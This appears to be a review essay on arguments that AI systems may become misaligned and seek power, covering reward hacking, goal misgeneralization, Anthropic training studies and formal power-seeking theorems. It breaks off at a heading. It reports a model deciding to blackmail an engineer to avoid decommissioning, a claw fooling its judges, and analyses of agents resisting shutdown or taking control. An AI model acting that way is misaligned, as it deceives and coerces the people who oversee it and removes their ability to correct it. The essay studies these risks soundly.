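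Reward misspecification occurs when the rewards used to train an AI do not match what its designers want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train a robot claw to grasp a ball by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. This fooled the judges, who rewarded the system for appearing to grasp the ball rather than for grasping it.

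In goal misgeneralization, the system earns its rewards in training by doing the task as intended, but learns a different goal from the intended one. In a 2022 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes in a simple game, where each box required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers put the program in a version with more keys than boxes, it was still good at the game's basic skills, but it used them to keep collecting keys it didn't need.

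Ngo and colleagues point out that making a system more capable can make this second failure worse. A system that plans with a more accurate model of the world will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

Some AI researchers also expect misspecified rewards to become harder to notice. A system that knows how people train and test it can work out which misbehaviour they will catch. When designers punish the misbehaviour they find, they may teach the system either to behave well or to misbehave where they won't look, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside. For the same reason, people who reward a system for seeming to care about humans can't be sure that it does.

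### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad calls the step from such failures to catastrophe the "argument from misalignment" and does not think it works. He accepts that some rewards will be wrong, that some goals will generalize badly, and that developers will miss some of these problems. But the argument requires a system whose goals outweigh any concern about disempowering humans, and slight misalignment, such as overvaluing green tea, is not enough. Thorstad says that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to this, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

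Thorstad mainly criticizes a story from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every human tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad thinks the story would be plausible if programmers had to write the goal in code for a machine with no information about the goal's purpose. But he argues that language models can already explain why nobody should cure cancer this way. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available, whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the purpose of curing cancer is to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad also expects a system trained on text about almost every subject to misgeneralize less than a program trained only on keys and boxes.

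People who ask a current model for a cancer cure do not have to list everything they want it to leave alone, because it can fill in most of the list itself. The omitted-variables argument is therefore much weaker than it used to be for instructions. It still applies to training, because developers still train models with reward scores that cover only part of what they want.

Defenders of the argument can also reply that a system may understand human values without being motivated by them. A good con artist, for example, knows what his victims care about. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can predict what people would say about giving everyone tumours, but developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so a model might give this answer whether or not it would act accordingly.

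*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In this report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers put models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by acting unethically. In one situation, a company is about to decommission an AI whose stated purpose is to serve American interests, and the AI has learned that the engineer in charge is having an affair. One model wrote that using this information "could be considered blackmail" and called it an ethical grey area. It recognized the moral problem but gave it too little weight, and decided to use the information anyway because being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests.

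This supports the defenders' reply, but it doesn't show that the model would accept the disempowerment of humanity, because the story put only one man's marriage and one program's survival at stake. It also doesn't show whether training can make a system act on what it understands. Newer evidence on that question supports both sides.

### How far good behaviour carries over

Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in situations much like the test. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

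The most efficient training material was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice but has no dilemma of its own and takes no action outside the chat. This training matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

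These results are good evidence for Thorstad's side. If models understood ethics only well enough to talk about it, practice in giving advice should not have changed how they acted. After the advice training, the model facing decommissioning considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted the company's decision.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports similar success with a wider set of problems. In the study, AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

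But *Teaching Claude Why* also reports that training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations, so anyone who looked only at the test score would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

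Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct seems to have depended partly on playing the Claude character it had learned. Even Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently when researchers ask what Claude thinks than when they ask what it thinks itself.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how little developers can infer about a model's values from the examples they train it on. The researchers trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. As with the keys-and-boxes program, the training fitted more than one goal. In this case, though, the researchers could choose which values the models took from the training, and they used the method to make models behave better.

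In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove bad behaviour. They studied traits of Google's Gemini models, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, and found that this tendency came largely from the older "teacher" model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's made the blackmail disappear, but deleting those questions and answers did not. They still do not know what in the data transmits the behaviour.

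In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could see that the blackmailing model understood what it was doing because it wrote its reasoning down. With a newer model, they may find it harder to tell whether it missed a moral problem or noticed it and carried on.

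Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that many kinds of training carry over badly. The few that carried over well did so in mid-sized models and on a limited set of tests, and the researchers do not claim that these would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

Together, the findings suggest that current methods are unlikely to produce a machine as single-minded as the sand-counter, and much more likely to produce a system with real but patchy concern for people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose whether to go with what Claude 3 Opus or an average human would want after learning more and thinking it through, he would probably choose Claude. He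 is still very worried about later models.

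## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words, and some critics answered that such worries come from treating machines as if they were people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and four co-authors tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They proved that in many simple environments an agent can seek power without a humanlike urge for it. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, and an agent loses its options when people switch it off.

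The theorems use "power", "most" and "optimal" in technical senses, so their result is narrower than the claim that advanced AI will seek power over people, which a reader might expect from the title alone.

### States, rewards and discounting

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model that works like a one-player board game. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, like the squares on a board. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. A policy assigns an action to every state.

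The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two, and a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond its next move, while one with γ near 1 values the distant future almost as much as the present. The optimal policy collects the highest discounted total, and V*(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

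The model leaves a lot out. Its agent sees the full state of its environment and follows an optimal policy. It is also the only agent, so any people are part of the environment.

### Power as a number

Philosophers often define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and a person in handcuffs has little of it. Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a formula:

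Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s. E is an average over possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. Power is how well the agent could do from state s, averaged over the goals it might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 on every step has a total of 10 when γ is 0.9. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1, the reward per step.

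Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent can never leave the shutdown state, so it gets that state's reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards is 2/3 on average. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n+1).

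This definition counts every possible plan, including plans the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a version of power that counts only the policies an agent knows.

### A worked case

In a simple example, a robot can let people shut it down or go on to any of n other end states, and it stays forever in the one it reaches. Its reward depends only on which end state that is. The rewards for all n + 1 end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n+1).

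| Other end states (n) | Chance that shutdown is best | Power of a robot that can choose among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 |

The chances in the middle column are the same for any such distribution. The powers in the right column are for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a shut-down robot has a power of 0.50 in every row.

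The robot avoids shutdown for the same reason that a person with a favorite among a hundred towns, and no special tie to the one where she was born, will probably want to move. Her favorite is probably one of the other ninety-nine.

But nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Designers who want a robot to accept shutdown can try to give shutdown a high reward, and the 1% in the last row doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

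### Shuffling the rewards

Turner and colleagues therefore start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, rather than relying on random goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has only three possible endings. The player dies at once by running into a ghost, or escapes and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. If the rewards for these endings are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them.

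| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Dying is best in two cases out of six, whichever three different numbers are used as rewards. Turner and colleagues compare the shuffled versions to voters. When they write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that the action wins or ties this vote whatever the original rewards were. It ties, for example, if every state has the same reward.

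Their first main result concerns an agent choosing between two paths. Suppose one path offers all the options of the other, with the states renamed, and possibly more. If the agent can reach the states on each path only by taking that path now, the path with more options is optimal for most reward functions and usually gives the agent more power. This holds for any discount rate, but it requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which is rare in practice.

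The second result applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of end states. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but it is unlikely to stay there for ever, because there are so many other places to stay. It can't leave shutdown once it has entered it, so it has to avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. In the full game of Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings, most reward functions therefore favour escaping from the ghost.

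In these results, the option that gives an agent more power is usually the best one, but not always. Turner and colleagues prove that exceptions exist with a small environment, and a one-way road with three villages gives the same numbers. A traveller at a junction can take a path to the first village or the second. From the first she can reach all three, and from the second only the second and third. The path to the first village gives her more power (3/4 against 2/3). But it is the better path only if she likes the first village best, which has a probability of 1/3, because otherwise it is a detour on the way to the village she prefers.

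### What remains a conjecture

Turner and colleagues proved that in finite environments with the right structure, most shuffled versions of any reward function favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They did not prove that the agent will take anything from anyone, and they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They conjecture, by extrapolation, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they write that they do not yet understand formally when or why an agent that seeks power in their sense would disempower others.

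Keeping options open can make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Most reward functions favour not breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one.

### A model with resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals with resources directly. An agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe, and these resources determine what it can do in each region. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it is indifferent to a region if every state there has the same value.

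Benson-Tilsen and Soares's central idea is the "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back everything it borrows and yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about an agent that could carry out such a plan in some region.

If the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare what the plan requires, at least one of its best strategies includes taking resources there. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere, all of its best strategies include taking them. If the agent does care about the region, it still takes the resources when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region. For example, an agent that could lose at most 5 points by ruining a region will take resources from it to gain 6 points elsewhere.

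They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can then use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region of ten bits that the agent doesn't care about, and there are ten 0s in a region it does care about. The agent burns all ten of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s.

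An agent that cares about the people's region still doesn't leave it alone. It turns as many bits there as it can into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. If the people liked their bits in the pattern 0101010101, they lose that pattern whether or not the agent cares about their region.

Turner found this persuasive when he first read it. He wrote in *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* that he was surprised anyone had proved instrumental convergence, even in a toy model, and that it made him slightly more worried about AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warned that people who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find the theorems trivial. Their agent knows the consequences of everything it does and is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely.

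Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that the theorems are plausible but does not think they reveal much. He cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and he finds it no more surprising that a machine indifferent to people would treat them badly. In his view, the argument needs to show that many different agents would treat people badly, including agents that care about them, and designers could simply give the region containing people a high weight.

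Thorstad is right that the model takes the agent's values as given and doesn't explain why designers would give the people's region a low weight. His remedy of giving it a high weight is less convincing. In the Bit Universe, that makes the agent fill the region with 1s, which helps the people there only if they like 1s. Designers would also have to give the agent the right preferences about the region. He also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action non-catastrophic, and value the action less when that probability is low. This would help if developers could choose an agent's goals that precisely, but current training methods don't reliably let them.

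### Thorstad's objections to Turner

Thorstad has three objections to the results on keeping options open. The first is that they concern shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe is about conquest. Knowing that a machine would resist shutdown would be useful if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the machine would try. An agent can seek power in Turner's sense to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

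This objection is correct about what the theorems prove. A machine that resists shutdown must at least stop whoever is trying to shut it down, and people might remain a threat to it until they were quite powerless. But that depends on how much of a threat people pose and how easily the machine could remove it, and the theorems don't cover either question.

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most reward functions favour going in. In the worked case, there are 99 other end states and people replace shutdown with 9,900 dreams, each with its own random reward, so the best end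 state is a dream about 99% of the time.

Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorem has two replies, both uncomfortable. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that counting states is a bad way to predict what an agent will do. If all 9,900 dreams have the same reward, the chance that dreaming is best falls back to 1%. If the robot sees no difference between the 99 waking states either, the chance rises to 50%.

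The second reply could add that people will mostly train AI systems to do things in the outside world. A delivery robot's goal depends on whether parcels have arrived, which varies between waking states but not between dreams. This is a good reason to expect the robot to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. However, it relies on judging which goals people are likely to give a robot, and the theorem was meant to make that unnecessary.

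Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It will let people shut it down, even though most shuffled versions of its goals would make it resist. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those four numbers, 18 make a crime the best option. He is still unlikely to commit one, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to.

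Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's post explaining the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes a pattern across many goals. He also wrote that readers would not learn from it when to seek power for their own goals.

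So the share of shuffled goals that favour resisting shutdown isn't the probability that a real system will resist. It does suggest that developers can't rely on luck to make a system accept shutdown. Something in its training has to do that, as Thorstad's upbringing did for him. The experiments on Claude models in the previous section suggest that training can do this to some extent, but not yet reliably.

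### Turner's second thoughts

Turner drew much stronger conclusions at first. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he predicted that most objectives anyone could formally specify would give a very intelligent AI a reason to seize control of the world. He also wrote that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours.

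He later became more cautious about applying the theorems to trained systems. A footnote in a later version of the original paper warns that the paper assumes a reward function reasonably describes what the trained agent wants. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not always. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards shape how a network behaves but don't guarantee that it will try to get as much reward as possible. The key-collecting program is a simple example.

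Turner eventually told a critic that he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for systems that plan towards goals they represent internally. But a theorem about the best policy for a reward function does not show what goals a system trained with that reward function will have.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to agents that do not choose optimally. They replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. Any decision-making method has settings that someone could change, such as the reward function in a training run. A method is retargetable from one kind of outcome to another if rearranging the settings can always switch it from the first kind to the second. Suppose there are n such rearrangements for every setting that leads to the first kind, and they never produce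 the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second kind as to the first.

In the small Pac-Man game, each setting that leads to the ghost has two rearrangements that lead to fruit instead. The theorem does not require the agent to maximize anything. Suppose an agent's setting is a number from 1 to 6, and it runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. This agent is far from a rational planner, but it survives under five of the six settings. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

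Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not train a player to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that searches much more widely, could train players to reach far more of the temple. The game has many more screens outside the first room than inside it, so for a capable enough method most reward settings favour leaving. Similarly, Turner and Tadepalli thought that the AI agents of 2022 were not dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stop their designers from switching them off, and that this protection would disappear as training improved.

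This result answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's third objection. Developers choose the settings, and if they can direct a method toward many outcomes, they can also direct it toward good ones. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results are not worrying if the AI shares human interests. They also say it is speculation that different reward settings would produce different goals inside the trained system.

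### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), bring training into the mathematics. They consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Several goals usually fit this description. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

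Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. They start with a goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it could collect the same reward many times in the other state, so after the swap it will carry on if it cares enough about the future. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training.

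If there are n states like this, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9. This is the same result as in the worked case, but it now counts only the goals that training has not ruled out.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they had to make. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn at random from all the goals that fit its training. The agent must give a lot of weight to future rewards. No state can have a negative reward, because an agent that could get only negative rewards might choose shutdown. And the new situation must be different enough that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training.

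The last assumption would not usually hold for an office assistant in an unfamiliar meeting, because it could soon return to familiar tasks. If its developers had trained it to accept shutdown, the shutdown state would no longer be new, and this proof would not apply.

The assumption of a random choice matters most. It lets the theorem turn a count of goals into a probability, but there is little reason to think that training works like this. When researchers at Anthropic trained a model to give ethical advice, it also behaved better in quite different situations where it had to act. That would be very unlikely if the model's goals in new situations were a random draw from all those its training allowed. Training therefore favours some of these goals over others, although nobody can yet reliably say which.

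The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that results that need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

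## What decision theory adds: the models of Gallow and Tarsney

The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney test Bostrom's thesis in more general settings than the theorems on power-seeking do. They ask what we should expect an agent to choose if we know nothing about its goals, and both find some truth in the thesis. Gallow emphasizes how little it predicts. Tarsney agrees that this is often the case, but thinks the thesis predicts much more about an agent that could take almost complete control.

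### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody designed. He gives each possible world, meaning a complete history of everything that ever happens, a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers meet three conditions. Their expected value is the same for every world. Each number is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And how much Sia likes some worlds is no guide to how much she likes the others. She is rational in the standard sense, so she picks the option with the highest expected utility.

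Gallow doubts that a real AI's desires would be random, since training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task. He also isn't sure that a superintelligence would have desires at all. He grants Bostrom both assumptions for the sake of argument.

Because a world is a complete history, it includes how Sia gets what she wants. If she likes calculating the digits of pi, she might prefer a history in which she never stops calculating to one in which she pauses to turn people into computers. If her only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

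Gallow proves that for any two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If Sia can only seize a power station or leave it alone, she is equally likely to do either. With three or more options the odds can be uneven, and Gallow calls Sia biased towards an option if her chance of choosing it from n options is greater than 1/n. He finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can press one of three buttons. Button A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of two worlds on the toss of a coin. All five worlds are different, and how much she likes each is drawn independently from the same bell curve. She then presses A 36.6% of the time and B and C 31.7% each. The value of B or C to her is the average of two worlds, which is less often extreme than the value of a single world. A is therefore the most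 likely to be the best option, and also the most likely to be the worst.

Sia also tends to keep her desires. In one of Gallow's cases, she will end up with one of two prizes. If she keeps her desires, she will choose the prize she likes better, and if she changes them, she will certainly choose the first. She could therefore keep her desires and take the first prize, keep them and take the second, or change them and take the first. If her liking for each of these three outcomes comes from the same distribution, each is her favourite a third of the time. Two of them involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them two times in three.

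The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only 10% of the time, just as shutdown was for the robot with nine other end states, so she usually waits.

### What the biases leave out

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, the other four items on Bostrom's list. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't be sure what she would choose once she is smarter.

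A plan that leaves an agent more choices can also be more likely to kill it. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most nine rounds, Sia has ten plans: stop at once, play once and stop, and so on up to playing all nine rounds. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she pulls the trigger at least once 90% of the time and dies about half the time.

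The roulette game also shows how strange random desires are. Sia plays because a history in which she dies in the third round is as likely to please her as any other, which would rarely be true of an agent with work to finish.

Gallow does not think these biases give Sia a clear reason to remove humanity. The success of such a plan would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, so it might leave more to chance than the alternatives. People might try to change her desires, but they might also help her satisfy them. A future without people might offer her fewer choices, because thinking agents tend to force decisions on one another. Even if a bias did favour extinction, it would not make extinction likely. Similarly, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

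The point about fewer choices is weaker than the others because it depends only on the number of decisions, not on how much they can achieve. The owner of an empty house may make fewer decisions in a day than a lodger in a crowded one and still be able to do more with the house.

### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and one reader argued that he was wrong to compare complete plans. Even if any two plans are equally likely to please an agent with random desires, the reader said, nearly all of the best plans could still begin with the same step.

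Suppose a machine has ten days to move sand between two yards. It can move one tonne a day by hand, or it can spend the first day fetching a digger and then move ten tonnes a day. Nobody knows whether it wants as much sand as possible in the east yard or in the west. One plan is to move 10 tonnes east by hand, and another is to fetch the digger and move 90 tonnes east. A machine that wants sand in the east prefers the digger plan, and one that wants it in the west prefers the hand plan, because it moves less sand east. The machine is equally likely to prefer either plan, as Gallow's theorem requires. But whichever yard it wants the sand in, its best plan begins with fetching the digger.

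The example works because a machine that values having 89 tonnes in the east yard will value having 90 slightly more. Under Gallow's assumptions, we could infer nothing about how much it values 90 tonnes from how much it values 89, and much of the digger's advantage would disappear. Other readers of the draft objected to this assumption because most agents with recognizable goals value similar outcomes similarly.

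Gallow replied that he didn't know what random desires would favour in the reader's much larger example. More plans may begin with a step that gains power, but those plans also tend to be less predictable, and the biases he described would have opposite effects. He had chosen the most natural way he could think of to make desires random, and he invited critics to suggest a better one. One reader thought that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that real training produces.

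### Tarsney's definition of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities. His agent also maximizes expected utility and has random goals, but he assumes less about those goals. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he allows the values the agent assigns to different outcomes to be related.

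Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, using an agent with random goals that must choose between a position with more power and one with less. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Which of these holds depends on what "a wider range" means.

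If one restaurant serves everything its neighbour serves plus one more dish, a customer who cares only about the food can't do worse there, and she will do better if the extra dish is her favourite. Tarsney proves that this kind of power, having all the same options and more, is strictly convergent.

Choosing the stronger position is absolutely convergent if that position lets the agent do better whichever outcomes it prefers. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent in the weaker position gets each with a probability of 1/3. In the stronger position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the stronger position.

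The result is weaker when the two positions offer different things. Suppose one travel agency offers a 1/2 chance of a holiday in Athens, a 1/3 chance of Berlin and a 1/6 chance of staying at home. A second agency offers a choice of two deals, both with the same 1/6 chance of staying at home. One gives a 1/3 chance of Athens and 1/2 of Berlin, and the other gives 1/6 and 2/3. Swapping Athens and Berlin in the first agency's offer produces the first of these deals, so the second agency has an equivalent of that offer plus an extra deal. But customers who prefer Athens will still go to the first agency, and those who prefer Berlin would go to the second even without the extra deal. Power of this kind is therefore only weakly convergent.

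Tarsney thinks his definition covers several items on Bostrom's list. A living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and free information never reduces an agent's options. Money and energy help with most aims, although he admits that saying they help with all of them is an idealization.

Gallow had warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. An ability gained without giving anything up never leaves an agent worse off, but he pointed out that the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but thinks they still matter, partly because they show that an agent may take a risk to gain power.

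### Why power cannot always be ranked

Because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, Tarsney considers measures of power that rank every pair of positions. He proves that no such measure can also predict which position in each pair a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares the power to prevent an outcome with the power to promote one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with the power to prevent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with the power to promote can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives its favourite a 25% chance. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

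| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes equally and hates one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome and no others | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote them. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which position a random agent will choose. That requires information about agents' goals, which a better definition of power wouldn't provide.

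### One dominant agent or one among many

This problem disappears when one position offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With it, both agents in the table would get what they want 100% of the time. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney shows that power close to it would be almost as attractive.

How strongly taking control attracts an agent depends on its chance of success and its alternatives. Suppose an agent that tries to take control scores 1 if it succeeds and gets its favourite outcome, and 0 if it fails. If it expects to score 0.4 by leaving things as they are, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 40%. A system far stronger than everyone else might have a 95% chance, and it would try unless it expected to score more than 0.95 by leaving things as they are. One of many systems of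 similar strength might have a 2% chance, and it would try only if it expected to score less than 0.02 otherwise.

Tarsney concludes that convergence may reveal little about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. His result is much more informative about a system with a good chance of taking control.

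Gallow does not apply his biases to this contrast, but they fit it. A takeover that was almost certain to succeed might leave little to chance and open up many later choices, so both biases would favour it. A takeover that depended on how a hundred rivals responded would leave a lot to chance.

An agent can have even absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can gain power only if others lose some. Tarsney leaves it to future research to work out when a power-seeking agent would have reason to disempower others.

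### The assumption that divides them

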